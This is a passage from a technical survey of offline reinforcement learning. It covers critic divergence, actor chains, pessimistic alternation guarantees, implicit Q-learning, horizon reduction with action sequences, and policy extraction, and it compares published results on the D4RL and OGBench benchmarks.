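The gap closes if the bracket is negative, but if it is positive, the target moves further than the estimate, so the gap widens and the next update is larger. Yue and colleagues call this growth self-excitation. The same thing happens in the one-feature example from the discussion of DR3, except that here the gradients of all the weights replace the last layer's features.

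With a whole dataset, the bracket becomes a matrix with one row and one column for each transition:

$$A=\gamma\,G(X^*,X)-G(X,X)$$

Each G contains the kernel values between two lists of inputs. The self-excitation measure is the largest eigenvalue of A, and training diverges if it is positive. Raising γ raises the first term, which is consistent with the experiments. On the D4RL tasks tested, runs with larger γ had a positive measure, and those were the runs in which the critic's values passed a million.

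The theory also predicts how Q-values diverge. For a two-layer network trained with plain gradient descent, the inverse of the Q-value should fall linearly to zero at a finite step. Yue and colleagues fitted a line to steps 450 to 500 of one run and predicted a breakdown at step 605, where the network's outputs did stop being valid numbers. With Adam, the usual optimiser, Q-values should grow as training time raised to the power of the number of layers. The Q-values of their three-layer critics did grow with the cube of training time.

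Ordinary critics are prone to this because of how they extrapolate. Far from the data, a network with ReLU units (which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged) behaves like a linear function, so its gradient grows with the size of the input. Yue and colleagues mapped a small network in which a change at a point near the origin produced a change about 4.5 times as large at a distant point. With that ratio in the update above, and k(x,x) = 1, γ = 0.99 and η = 0.01, the gap grows by about 3.5% per step, or thirtyfold in 100 steps. Layer normalisation rescales the hidden values before each nonlinearity, so they can't keep growing as the input moves away. The kernel of a normalised network, mapped the same way, peaked at the training point and faded with distance.

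The derivation assumes that the policy's actions eventually stop changing. In the experiments, they settled at the edge of the allowed range, where an unnormalised critic tends to give its largest values. The policy has to select extreme actions to start the process, but the values then grow without further policy improvement. A fixed policy that took the same extreme actions could produce the same growth in values, so this failure is not iterative error exploitation, even though both end in huge overestimates.

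The theory leaves out the cloning penalties and slowly moving target networks that practical methods use. Yue and colleagues also can't yet explain why the policy settles as it does.

### How much of the collapse was a network fault

Yue and colleagues' experiments with Diffusion-QL come closest to a direct test. Diffusion-QL is built like TD3+BC, but its actor is a diffusion model, which produces an action by gradually removing noise from a random start. On a large AntMaze dataset with a weak cloning penalty, its return rose to a decent level, then the values diverged and the return fell to zero. A penalty twenty times stronger prevented the divergence but kept the policy so close to the poor recorded behaviour that it never left the maze. Adding layer normalisation to the critic while keeping the weak penalty stabilised the values and kept the return up. The critic's targets still depended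 on the policy in that run, so preventing the collapse had not required decoupling the critic from the policy.

Diffusion-QL's published scores average 75.4 over six AntMaze datasets, but each is the best score from a whole training run. When Yue and colleagues reran the code and averaged the last ten checkpoints, they got 29.6, and on one medium maze the score fell from a best of 79.8 to 0.0. Their normalised version averaged 80.8 by the same measure. They also tried the DR3 regulariser on Diffusion-QL but found no real benefit, even after a thorough search over its weight.

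The result is more modest when data are scarce. Yue and colleagues kept a random 1% of the transitions in nine locomotion datasets. This breaks up the trajectories, so most next states have no recorded action. Every method they tested diverged, including those with cloning penalties or conservative values. Layer normalisation raised CQL's total score from about 50 to 300 and TD3+BC's from 70 to 228. But 228 points over nine tasks averages only 25 per task, so most of the loss from having so little data remained after the values stopped diverging. On the full locomotion datasets, normalisation changed little.

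So when values diverge, the network is mostly the cause, and many of the most dramatic failures on AntMaze seem to be of this kind. A lack of normalisation can't explain the other failures. Brandfonbrener and colleagues' gridworld policies got worse even though the values were stored in a table, which has no layers to normalise, and ReBRAC without its actor penalty scored 11.4 even with layer normalisation. A normalised critic can still give an untried action a finite, plausible but wrong value. Repeating Brandfonbrener and colleagues' HalfCheetah runs with a normalised critic would show how much each cause contributed to the crash they saw.

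### Chains of actors

Anchoring the actor to the data keeps it safe but also limits how much it can improve. Choi and colleagues asked in September 2026 whether several small steps, each anchored to the result of the last, could go further than one large step. Their method trains K actors at the same time. The first is an ordinary TD3+BC actor. Each later actor maximises the critic's value minus its squared distance from the actor before it, and only the last is deployed. Each actor gets an equal share, T/K, of a total step size T. With K = 1, the method is TD3+BC with α = 2T.

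A small example shows why a chain of steps can reach points that a single step can't. Suppose the loss to minimise is ½(x² + 2y²) and the start is (1, 1). One step of size h, penalised by squared distance from the start, ends at (1/(1+h), 1/(1+2h)). Two steps of size 1 end at (1/4, 1/9). A single step needs h = 3 to reach x = 1/4, but then y is 1/7, so no choice of h gives the chain's endpoint. The new endpoint is not guaranteed to be a better policy when the critic is wrong.

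They tested 18 values of T on nine D4RL locomotion tasks with four seeds each:

| Total step size T | TD3+BC, mean score | Four actors, mean score | TD3+BC, cases below 20 | Four actors, cases below 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 1.5 | 66.6 | 69.1 | 0% | 1.9% |
| Above 1.5, up to 10 | 41.9 | 79.9 | 27.8% | 0% |
| Above 10, up to 40 | 19.3 | 41.4 | 66.7% | 37.5% |

The 38-point lead in the middle row can mislead because Choi and colleagues drew the boundaries after seeing the results. The middle range starts just past TD3+BC's best setting and ends where the four-actor chain's high scores begin to drop. As a fairer check, they chose T for each method on two of the simulated bodies and tested it on the third. The chain then averaged 78.4 and TD3+BC 74.8, with the chain 17.1 points ahead on Hopper and 8.9 behind on HalfCheetah.

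In a four-actor chain, only the first actor supplies actions for the critic's targets. The other three have no effect on the critic, so the design is partly decoupled. The first actor has the same loss as TD3+BC at a quarter of the total step. A chain with T = 4 therefore trains the same critic as TD3+BC with T = 1, which is well inside TD3+BC's safe range, and then uses the later actors to move further from the data.

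Most of the gain comes from that gentler loop. In the middle range, the chain's first actor alone averaged 70.4, about 28 points above TD3+BC at the same T. The remaining actors added 9.1 points, with a 95% interval from −5.4 to 23.6. For T between 12 and 20, the first actor fell to 52.4 and the later ones added nothing on average.

Re-anchoring each actor to its predecessor, the idea that motivated the method, showed no average benefit. In a matched comparison, Choi and colleagues anchored the last three actors either to their predecessors or all to the first actor. Re-anchoring changed the mean score by −0.73 points, with an interval from −10.6 to 8.1. It raised the score by 24.9 points on Hopper-medium and lowered it by 32.8 on HalfCheetah-expert. In two HalfCheetah-expert runs tracked actor by actor, the second actor scored badly under both schemes. The later actors recovered when anchored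 to the first actor, but under re-anchoring each started from the bad policy before it and the return kept falling.

They also built chains on IQL's decoupled critic. The first actor was trained with advantage-weighted regression, and later actors took further steps from it. On Hopper-medium-replay, extra actors helped at moderate step sizes. On the expert datasets for Hopper and HalfCheetah, at T = 1.5, the single actor kept its high return, but deeper chains collapsed to scores below 20. Scores fell with the number of actors rather than with training time, even though the policy could not corrupt the critic. Even with fully decoupled value learning, several improvement steps against the same critic can move a policy to actions that the expert data don't cover.

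### What actor drift does to the critic's loss

*Proximal Action Replacement for Behavior Cloning Actor-Critic in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examines both how the anchor can keep the actor from the best action and the danger of loosening it. For example, in a task with a single decision where the true value of an action a is −‖a‖², the best action is 0. If the recorded actions centre on b, an actor that maximises λ times this value minus its squared distance from b settles at b/(1 + λ). With λ = 1, it stops halfway between b and the best action, however long it trains and however accurate the critic is.

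The danger is the subject of a theorem that bounds the critic's lowest achievable loss from below:

$$\min_Q \mathcal L(Q)\;\ge\;\mu\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\big\|\pi(s')-\beta(s')\big\|^2\Big]$$

Here β(s′) is the behaviour policy's action, and μ measures how much the critic's slope with respect to the action varies. The proof uses the variance of the target. The critic gives one number for each state–action pair, so at best it can match the average target, and the spread around that average stays in the loss. Suppose an action leads equally often to two states, and a drift of 0.2 raises the value by 0.2 in one and lowers it by 0.2 in the other. If the targets otherwise agree, the drift adds 0.04γ² to the loss, and doubling the drift quadruples that amount.

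This argument is narrower than the formula suggests. If each action leads to a single next state, as in a deterministic simulator, a deterministic actor produces no spread, and μ has to be zero for the bound to hold. The proof also requires the drift's own variance to outweigh any cancellation with the rest of the target. A higher loss doesn't necessarily mean a worse critic, since a noisy target can be exactly right on average. In the Asterix runs described earlier, the critic got worse while its loss stayed small. The theorem describes one way drift can make value learning harder, but it doesn't establish that drift causes overestimation.

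PAR replaces the recorded action in the cloning penalty with an action from a delayed copy of the actor when that action lies closer to the direction in which the critic's value rises. A weight reduces the replacement's influence if its value is far from typical for that state. Over nine locomotion tasks, PAR raised TD3+BC's mean score from 75.3 to 87.7, but without the weight the mean was 74.3. The unweighted version still improved Hopper-medium-replay from 60.9 to 95.2, but it averaged about 81 on the three medium-expert datasets, compared with 99.6 for plain TD3+BC. An anchor that follows the policy therefore helped on varied data but hurt on narrow data, which is similar to what Choi and colleagues found with re-anchoring. The full method's gain may be somewhat overstated, because the researchers set the weight's temperature separately for each type of dataset.

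### Guarantees for pessimistic alternation

Theory does allow an interleaved method to improve for many rounds without exploiting its own errors, provided that the critic is pessimistic in a specific sense. Xie and colleagues (2021), in *Bellman-consistent Pessimism for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, introduced an algorithm of this kind, pessimistic soft policy iteration. Li, Zhang and Jiang (2026), in *Beyond State-wise Mirror Descent*, restate it and extend its guarantee to large and continuous action spaces. In round k, the critic produces a pessimistic value function f_k for the current policy, and the actor updates

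$$\pi_{k+1}(a\mid s)\;\propto\;\pi_k(a\mid s)\,\exp\big(\eta f_k(s,a)\big)$$

After K rounds, the algorithm returns a policy that picks one of π₁ to π_K at random at the start of each episode and follows it throughout.

The guarantee compares this mixture with any chosen policy π_c, and it assumes that the critic meets two conditions in every round. The estimated return of the current policy may exceed its true return by at most ε_r/(1 − γ). And along the path of π_c, the critic may fall short of its own Bellman target by at most ε_b on average, which stops it from being pessimistic about everything. Then

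$$J(\pi_c)-J(\hat\pi)\;\le\;\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\left(V_{\max}\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(\pi_c\,\|\,\pi_1)}{2K}}+\varepsilon_r+\varepsilon_b\right)$$

where V_max is the largest possible return and the KL term measures how far the starting policy is from π_c in the states that π_c visits.

More rounds shrink the first term and don't change the others, so they only help in this setting. This is because the condition on the estimated return caps the discounted sum of the critic's errors along the policy's path, for every policy the loop produces. If the policy moves towards an overvalued action, the next critic has to lower its estimate, so the overestimate can't keep growing as it does in the two-state example.

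The bound depends on a strong assumption about the critic. Meeting both conditions typically requires data that cover the states and actions that π_c visits, and a class of value functions rich enough to represent the Bellman targets. The bound can also take many rounds to become small. With γ = 0.9, rewards between 0 and 1 and a KL term of 2, it takes 10,000 rounds to bring the first part down to a loss of 1, which is a tenth of the largest possible return.

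The algorithm also has no separate actor network, because its policy follows directly from the starting policy and the sum of all past critics. Li and colleagues show that adding such a network can break the guarantee. One set of weights then controls the actions in every state, so an update that helps in one state can hurt in another. Suppose the data visit states A and B equally often, and the actor does better than π_c by 1 in A and worse by 1 in B. These differences average to zero over the data, but if π_c spends 90% of its time in B, the actor is worse by 0.8 on average over the states π_c visits. Li and colleagues prove that any update using only statistics from the data distribution can lose a constant amount per round in this way, even with exact critics, unlimited data and good coverage.

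They recover a guarantee by assuming that the actor can represent the policy changes implied by the critic. One of their updates fits the critic's advantages by least squares, using the gradient of log π as features. Squared errors can't cancel between states, so a small error on the data implies a small error along the trajectories of π_c, up to the coverage factor. If the actor can't represent the advantages, an error remains that neither more data nor more rounds will remove. Their other update guards against the worst reweighting of the data that coverage allows. It is less sensitive to a poor match between actor and critic, but needs a reasonable estimate of how well the data cover π_c. Both analyses require a policy that assigns a smooth probability to each action, so they don't cover the deterministic actors in TD3+BC and ReBRAC.

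## Implicit Q-learning and the errors that remain in its values

The learned policy can't introduce errors into a one-step critic, but the critic values every action as if β chose all later actions. In *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning*, Kostrikov, Nair and Levine (2021) sought a critic that credits better behaviour many steps ahead without evaluating actions outside the data. Their method, implicit Q-learning (IQL), removes the actor from value learning but keeps the repeated improvement. It also keeps bootstrapping, so errors can still build up from one time step to the next.

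### How one-step values fade

Suppose a corridor has ten steps between the start and a reward of 1. At every step, half of the recorded actions move forward and the other half end the attempt with no reward. All ten forward moves are in the data, so a method could stitch them into a complete route. But β gets through the corridor only once in about a thousand attempts (0.5¹⁰), so a one-step critic gives the start a value of about 0.001. If another action at the start gives a guaranteed reward of 0.05, the one-step policy takes that instead. Even without this alternative, the critic's values for moving forward and giving up at the start differ by only about 0.002, which an ordinary approximation error can hide.

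Kostrikov and colleagues demonstrate the problem in a small U-shaped maze with a reward of 10 at the goal and γ = 0.9. A quarter of moves land in a random state. The dataset has one optimal trajectory and 99 trajectories of uniformly random actions. The one-step values shrank so quickly with distance from the goal that noise dominated them, and the resulting policy was far from optimal. IQL's values stayed close to optimal.

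### Two losses and an uneven average

IQL trains a state value V(s) alongside the critic Q(s,a):

$$L_V=\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}\Big[\big|\tau-\mathbb{1}(\bar Q(s,a)<V(s))\big|\,\big(\bar Q(s,a)-V(s)\big)^2\Big]$$

$$L_Q=\mathbb{E}_{(s,a,r,s')\sim D}\Big[\big(r+\gamma V(s')-Q(s,a)\big)^2\Big]$$

The second loss is ordinary squared error. The first is expectile regression, which gives a weight of τ to recorded actions with values above V(s) and 1 − τ to those with values below it. With τ = 0.5 the weights are equal and V(s) is the mean of the recorded actions' values. A higher τ moves V(s) towards the values of the better actions.

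Take the state in which the robot arm has just picked up the cube. Suppose a fifth of the recorded actions there carry the cube to the drawer and are worth 0.9, while the rest are worth 0.2. With τ = 0.5, V is the mean, 0.34. With τ = 0.9, it is

$$\frac{0.9\times0.2\times0.9+0.1\times0.8\times0.2}{0.9\times0.2+0.1\times0.8}\approx0.68$$

With γ = 0.99, the target for picking up the cube is therefore 0.34 in the first case and 0.68 in the second. The data are the same, but the second target gives the pick-up more credit for the good actions that sometimes follow it.

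These targets never include out-of-distribution actions, because both losses evaluate Q only at recorded state–action pairs and the target at s′ uses V, which takes no action as input. IQL obtains its policy by advantage-weighted regression, either during value learning or afterwards, and the policy doesn't affect V or Q.

In continuous tasks, the data rarely contain the same state twice, so most states have only one recorded action. The expectile of a single value is that value, so a network that fitted each state separately would learn V(s) = Q(s,a) for that state's action. Any improvement over the recorded actions therefore depends on the network generalizing across similar states, so that V(s) reflects good actions taken in nearby states.

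### Many rounds of improvement without an actor

Setting the derivative of the first loss to zero gives

$$V(s)=\frac{\sum_a \beta(a\mid s)\,w(s,a)\,Q(s,a)}{\sum_a \beta(a\mid s)\,w(s,a)},\qquad w=\tau \text{ if } Q(s,a)>V(s),\ \text{otherwise } 1-\tau$$

V is the average Q-value under an implicit policy that multiplies by τ/(1 − τ) β's odds of choosing an action whose value exceeds V. With τ = 0.9, the factor is 9. Because Q's targets contain V, the learned values are those of continuing this improved behaviour in every later state. Each update carries the improvement back one more time step.

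The table shows how much this matters in the corridor. It gives the value of the start state for two datasets, one in which half of the recorded actions move forward and one in which a tenth do. The best possible value is 1.

| Recorded actions that move forward | τ = 0.5 | τ = 0.9 | τ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.001 | 0.35 | 0.90 |
| 10% | 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.001 | 0.42 |

When good actions are rare, τ = 0.9 is too low. The value halves at every step, and after ten steps it's as low as the one-step value in the easier dataset. Kostrikov and colleagues prove that as τ approaches 1, V approaches the best value achievable with actions that β sometimes takes. They note that a higher τ is harder to optimise, and used 0.9 on AntMaze and 0.7 on the locomotion tasks.

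IQL's implicit policy changes whenever Q changes, much as the maximum does in plain Q-learning. It is safer because it can only reweight recorded actions, and only by a limited factor. But recorded actions can also have wrong values. In the earlier two-state example, L was worth 1 and R was worth 0, but R led to an action d that the critic overvalued by 1 and that β took 5% of the time. If this error persists, IQL's estimate for R is 0.45 with τ = 0.5, 0.98 with τ = 0.7 and 2.89 with τ = 0.9. With τ = 0.9, IQL therefore ranks R above L, as the multi-step method did after its second round.

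In IQL, repeated improvement can still magnify an error in the value of a recorded action, such as one caused by a few lucky rewards in a rarely visited state. The limited factor caps this effect, and τ plays much the same role as the strength of the penalty for leaving β in an interleaved method.

### Results on mazes

Kostrikov and colleagues compared IQL with a one-step method and two interleaved methods on D4RL. The one-step scores are for Brandfonbrener and colleagues' version that uses advantage-weighted regression, so both decoupled methods extract their policies similarly.

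| Dataset | One-step | TD3+BC | CQL | IQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AntMaze umaze | 64.3 | 78.6 | 74.0 | 87.5 |
| AntMaze umaze-diverse | 60.7 | 71.4 | 84.0 | 62.2 |
| AntMaze medium-play | 0.3 | 10.6 | 61.2 | 71.2 |
| AntMaze medium-diverse | 0.0 | 3.0 | 53.7 | 70.0 |
| AntMaze large-play | 0.0 | 0.2 | 15.8 | 39.6 |
| AntMaze large-diverse | 0.0 | 0.0 | 14.9 | 47.5 |
| Locomotion (mean of 9) | 76.1 | 75.3 | 77.6 | 76.9 |

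On locomotion, where the data contain many near-optimal trajectories, the four methods score within three points of each other. On the medium and large mazes, which need stitching, the one-step method almost never reaches the goal. The one-step runs used different network and batch sizes, but IQL's own results also suggest that multi-step value learning helps in the mazes, because raising τ improved its AntMaze scores with everything else fixed.

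These results are good evidence for repeated improvement but weaker evidence for decoupling. CQL is interleaved and still does far better than the one-step method on the medium mazes, and ReBRAC, also interleaved, later outscored IQL on AntMaze. The size of IQL's lead over CQL is also uncertain. When Kostrikov and colleagues reran CQL before an online fine-tuning experiment, its total score over the six mazes was 151.5, about half the 303.6 in the table.

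The evidence that IQL trains stably is weaker than its reputation suggests. *AlignIQL* (2024) lists stable training among the reasons for interest in the method, but the original experiments report no runs long enough to compare with the long CQL runs that declined. In the fine-tuning experiment, IQL improved on all six mazes during a million steps of online learning, while CQL ended at zero on three of them. But online learning adds new data that can correct errors, so this result doesn't establish stability on a fixed dataset.

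IQL is also sensitive to some of its settings. *Improving and Benchmarking Offline Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2023) changed one implementation choice at a time and found that a high τ cut the total return by 16.2%, while training the policy and values separately instead of jointly cut it by 16.3%. IQL's critic learns the same values with or without an actor, so the second loss must come from how the policy learns. The training schedule therefore still matters when the critic is decoupled.

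### When luck looks like skill

Implicit Q-learning uses two losses because a high target r + γQ(s′,a′) may come from a lucky transition instead of a good action. Kostrikov and colleagues first considered a simpler, single loss that applies the uneven weights directly to this target, but rejected it for that reason. Suppose that throwing the cube lands it in the drawer one time in ten. Throwing is worth 0.1, but the 0.9-expectile of its outcomes is 0.5, so the single loss would rank it above a careful move that is always worth 0.3.

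With two losses, Q first averages over what happens after an action, and V then favours the better actions. This works only if Q does average. If every recorded throw started from a slightly different state, a large network could fit each outcome exactly and give the throws Q-values of 0 or 1, whose 0.9-expectile is 0.5 again. This is ordinary over-fitting, and it does more harm when τ is high. A low τ has the opposite problem in the corridor, where it makes a rare but good continuation look almost worthless.

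### Other in-sample losses

Other in-sample methods keep IQL's structure but replace the expectile. *Extreme Q-Learning* (2023) estimates a soft maximum over recorded actions by minimising

$$\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}\big[e^{x}-x-1\big],\qquad x=\frac{Q(s,a)-V(s)}{\lambda}$$

The solution is V(s) = λ log E[exp(Q(s,a)/λ)], where E averages over recorded actions. A small temperature λ brings V close to the highest recorded value, and a large one brings it close to the mean. In the pick-up example, λ = 0.1 gives V = 0.74.

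The exponential makes this loss sensitive to large errors. With λ = 0.1, a Q-value that exceeds V by 1 pulls on V about 3,400 times as strongly as one that exceeds it by 0.2, compared with five times as strongly under the expectile loss. A single overvalued pair can therefore dominate an update. *Stabilizing Extreme Q-learning by Maclaurin Expansion* (2024) replaces the exponential with the first terms of its power series. If x²/2 is the only term that remains in the loss, the loss is ordinary squared error and V estimates the mean under β. Adding more terms brings the estimate closer to the soft maximum but restores some of the sensitivity to large errors.

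Sparse Q-learning (SQL) derives its value loss from an explicit penalty for leaving the data. It ignores recorded actions whose values are too far below the others. A weaker penalty excludes more of these actions, so the estimates are based on fewer samples. According to *AlignIQL*, this framework also helps explain why a large τ can make IQL worse in practice.

### Errors that grow over time steps

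All these methods still train value estimates towards other value estimates. Suppose every target is too high by a small amount b. The next state's value is then also too high, and the errors along the path add up to b/(1 − γ), or 1,000 times b when γ = 0.999. If the target instead adds up n recorded rewards before it uses an estimate, the total error is b/(1 − γⁿ), or about 20 times b when n = 50. Neither formula depends on whether a learned policy affects the critic.

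Park, Frans and colleagues (2025), in *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, tested whether more data would overcome the problem. They generated datasets of 1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion transitions for four of the hardest OGBench tasks. In one task, a robot arm rearranges eight cubes. In two others, an arm solves a version of the game Lights Out, with 20 buttons in one and 24 in the other. In the last, a simulated humanoid walks through a giant maze. Scripted policies produced the data by pursuing random goals.

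The researchers removed as many other difficulties as they could. They gave the policies exact states instead of images and dropped test goals that might need unusual generalisation. They also checked that the same methods could solve versions with two cubes or 16 buttons. All networks used layer normalisation, so the divergence that Yue and colleagues described is unlikely to explain the results.

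The table gives success rates on the 20-button puzzle after a million gradient steps. SAC+BC is an interleaved method similar to TD3+BC, but its actions are partly random.

| Method | 1M transitions | 10M | 100M | 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IQL | 15% | 19% | 20% | 20% |
| SAC+BC | 15% | 19% | 19% | 19% |
| SAC+BC with n-step targets | 0% | 15% | 19% | 20% |
| SHARSA | 0% | 77% | 91% | 93% |

With a thousand times more data, IQL gained only five points. Its 20% success rate came from complete success on one of the five test goals and complete failure on the other four. SAC+BC levelled off at the same rate, so decoupling made no visible difference here. On the task with eight cubes, both methods failed completely with every dataset. Larger networks (up to 591 million parameters), ten critics instead of two, and training for 25 million steps each failed to improve SAC+BC consistently across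 the four tasks.

### A test that isolates the horizon

To study the horizon on its own, Park and colleagues built a task called combination-lock, which has H states in a line and two actions in each state. The correct action moves the learner forward, and the wrong one sends it back to the start. Every step gives a reward of -1 until the learner reaches the end. The data cover all states and both actions evenly, so no action is out-of-distribution. They compared ordinary DQN with a version that adds up 64 recorded rewards before it bootstraps, for H between 256 and 4,096.

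As H grew, ordinary DQN's success rate fell faster than the other version's. Both versions fitted their own targets about equally well, but ordinary DQN's values were much further from the true ones, and its errors increased with distance from the end. One would expect this pattern if small errors add up over time steps. A bigger network, a lower learning rate or a slower target network made little difference.

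The value errors are better evidence than the success rates because the 64-step version's targets make wrong actions easier to recognise. This version learned from runs of 64 correct or 64 wrong actions, so its target counts a mistake at the start as a loss of 64 steps, when the real loss is one step. Both versions also use a maximum in their targets, so the test doesn't completely separate errors over time steps from errors due to policy improvement.

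### What shorter horizons gained

On the humanoid maze with 100 million transitions, SAC+BC's success rate after a million gradient steps was 82% with n-step targets (n = 50) and 7% without them. The two versions had the same networks and losses except for the length of the target. By the end of training, at 5 million steps, the rates were 91% and 36%. IQL didn't collapse over the same period, but its success rate rose only from 4% to 17%.

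Contrastive reinforcement learning (CRL), which avoids bootstrapping, also worked on this task. It trains a classifier to recognise which states tend to follow an action, and uses the classifier's output as a value. After a million steps on 10 million transitions, CRL succeeded 88% of the time, against 3% for IQL, but it almost never succeeded on the puzzles.

Park and colleagues' method, SHARSA, shortens the horizon for both the values and the policy. A cloned high-level policy generates 32 candidate subgoals, each 25 or 50 steps ahead, and a SARSA critic that also works in jumps of that length picks the best one. A cloned low-level policy then moves towards it. Without the critic, the same hierarchy reached only 4% on the 20-button puzzle with a billion transitions, compared with SHARSA's 93%.

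SHARSA's critic evaluates only β. Replacing its SARSA values with IQL values at τ = 0.7 or 0.9 did not improve performance. Implicit improvement had been essential on AntMaze, but on these tasks shortening the horizon mattered more. SHARSA still reached only 20% on the eight-cube task at this point in training. It also assumes that the recorded behaviour is close to optimal within each jump, which isn't true of every log.

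### Valuing sequences of actions

An n-step target has a bias that more data can't remove. It includes the rewards from β's next n actions, so it undervalues a good first action if poor ones usually followed. One remedy is to give the critic the whole action sequence, so that it estimates Q(s, a₁,…,a_h). Poor later actions then lower the value of that sequence without lowering the value of others that start the same way. But a policy trained on such a critic has to choose all h actions at once and carry them out without reacting to what happens.

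In *Decoupled Q-Chunking* (Li, Park and Levine, 2025), the critic evaluates long action sequences, for example 25 actions, while the policy chooses only one or five. A second critic learns the value of the shorter sequence by expectile regression on the first critic's values, which approximates the value of the best recorded continuation. "Decoupled" in the title refers to the two sequence lengths, but the method, DQC, also separates value learning from policy learning, because its targets use a state value and no learned policy.

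The researchers compared four versions of the same actor-free method on six OGBench tasks, with ten seeds each. They tuned each version on every task. The versions in the first two columns differ only in how many steps the target covers before bootstrapping.

| Task | Target one time step ahead | n-step target | Equal sequence lengths | DQC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three cubes | 47% | 93% | 20% | 98% |
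| Four cubes | 0% | 27% | 35% | 92% |
| Eight cubes | 0% | 9% | 0% | 34% |
| Humanoid maze | 0% | 95% | 48% | 92% |
| 20-button puzzle | 19% | 93% | 20% | 96% |
| 24-button puzzle | 19% | 91% | 28% | 83% |

These results are the clearest evidence that decoupling does not remove errors over time steps. No actor affects any of these critics, yet lengthening the target raised the average success rate from 14% to 68%. DQC raised it further, to 83%, mostly by doing better on the tasks with four and eight cubes. The simpler n-step target did slightly better than DQC on the humanoid maze and the larger puzzle.

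Implicit improvement mattered more in DQC than in SHARSA. When Li and colleagues replaced the uneven weighting with equal weights in both places where DQC uses it, performance on the four-cube task dropped sharply.

Critics that evaluate action sequences also bring back the problem of luck. Suppose a dropped cube bounces left or right with equal probability, and the operator reaches in the right direction after seeing the bounce. In the data, "drop, then reach left" always succeeds, because the operator only reached left when the cube went left. If the arm repeats the sequence blindly, without reacting to the bounce, it fails half the time. Li and colleagues prove that such effects can lower a policy's return by almost half of the largest possible return, even when the data are consistent with blind execution on average and contain the optimal sequences. Choosing a new action after every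 step, as DQC can, reduces the damage but doesn't correct the critic's inflated value for the sequence.

### Separating the effects of decoupling and horizon

*DEAS* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) combines sequences of four or eight actions with IQL-style value learning, which the paper calls "detached". Its critic predicts a probability for each of many value ranges instead of a single number, and discounts rewards within a sequence more heavily than rewards between sequences. The paper tests the method on 30 OGBench tasks with ordinary rewards, five in each of six environments.

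The main comparison is with QC-FQL, an interleaved method that also evaluates action sequences. DEAS scored higher on the two puzzle environments (91% against 62%, and 82% against 69%) and with four cubes (64% against 45%). With three cubes, the two methods scored about the same (82% against 83%). On 5,000 held-out trajectories, DEAS's values were also closer to the actual returns, while QC-FQL overestimated more.

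DEAS differs from QC-FQL in several ways, so these scores don't measure the effect of decoupling alone. An ablation on the 16-button puzzle comes closer to isolating it. Detached learning with an ordinary squared error reached 63%, predicting value ranges without detached learning reached 75%, and combining the two reached 88%. Detached learning therefore added 13 points when the critic already predicted value ranges. By itself, it did no better than QC-FQL, which averaged 69% in that environment.

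Interleaving seems to be riskier with very little data. Kim and colleagues used critics to choose among the actions proposed by a large pretrained robot model on a real arm. The critics had only 25 attempts per task to learn from. The interleaved critic lowered the average partial-success score from 64.0% to 39.6%, while DEAS raised it to 78.4%. Each score comes from 20 trials on each of three objects, so the exact sizes of these effects are uncertain.

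When Kim and colleagues added longer, n-step targets to FQL, an interleaved method that estimates the value of single actions, the score fell in four of the six environments, for example from 50% to 36% in Scene. It rose only in the three-cube and four-cube environments, which also had larger datasets. They attribute the drops to bias from the recorded actions inside each n-step target, which matters less when the recorded behaviour is good over short stretches.

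Sequence length had the largest effect in the ablations. With both detached learning and the better loss, the score on the 16-button puzzle was 21% when the critic valued single actions, 75% when it valued sequences of four, and 88% with sequences of eight. The score fell to 51% with sequences of 16, but a larger actor raised it to 84%. The values were probably still useful at that length, but the smaller actor couldn't produce such long sequences well enough to benefit from them.

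## Extracting different policies from the same values

Researchers can train a decoupled critic once and derive several policies from it. If those policies perform differently, the values can't be the reason. Park and colleagues used this approach in *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?* to compare three common ways of extracting a policy. Advantage-weighted regression, which IQL uses, often made the poorest use of the critic.

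### One critic, three policies

They trained critics with IQL in all eight environments, with CRL in the two where the policy must reach arbitrary goals, and with SARSA in the other six, for a total of 16 combinations of environment and critic. The environments included AntMaze, Hopper, Walker2d, a simulated kitchen and a robot arm controlled from images alone. Two more came from ExORL, a benchmark of data that exploratory policies collected without being given a task.

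The researchers extracted policies from each critic using advantage-weighted regression, a behaviour-regularised policy gradient and best-of-N selection. They also separately varied the amount of data for the critic and the policy. If the score rises with more policy data but not with more value data, the critic already contains more information than the policy uses. The final version of the study reports 15,488 runs with eight seeds per setting, up from 7,744 runs with four seeds in an earlier count.

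For each amount of data, they tested each extraction rule at three or four strengths in the simulator and kept the best strength, so the results compare the rules at the best settings tested.

### Where the exponential weights come from

Peng, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *Advantage-Weighted Regression*, start from a constrained improvement problem. In each state, the new policy should choose actions with a high advantage but stay close to β:

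$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\big[A(s,a)\big]-\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,\beta(\cdot\mid s)\big)$$

The probabilities must sum to one. Setting the derivative with respect to π(a|s) to zero under this condition makes A(s,a) − λ log(π(a|s)/β(a|s)) the same for every action. Rearranging gives

$$\pi^{*}(a\mid s)=\frac{1}{Z(s)}\,\beta(a\mid s)\,\exp\!\big(A(s,a)/\lambda\big)$$

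where Z(s) makes the probabilities sum to one. This is the improvement step from the earlier two-state example, with λ in place of α.

A network can't usually represent π* exactly, so the next step fits a network π by minimising KL(π*‖π). Only the average of log π(a|s) under π* depends on the network. Because π* is a reweighted β, recorded actions can supply that average:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}\Big[\exp\!\big(A(s,a)/\lambda\big)\,\log\pi(a\mid s)\Big]$$

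This is behaviour cloning with a weight on each recorded action. Peng and colleagues leave out Z(s), which only changes how much each state counts. A small λ concentrates the weight on the best actions. As λ grows, every weight approaches 1 and the method becomes plain cloning, as *CAWR* (2025) points out.

The original algorithm estimated advantages from observed returns, without bootstrapping. *Optimality Inductive Biases and Agnostic Guidelines for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) found that, on every dataset tested, at least one other method beat it, and its value estimates seemed a natural explanation. Park and colleagues' design rules out that explanation because all their extraction rules share a critic.

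Their policy gradient, which they call DDPG+BC, instead maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}\big[Q(s,\mu(s))+\alpha\log\pi(a\mid s)\big]$$

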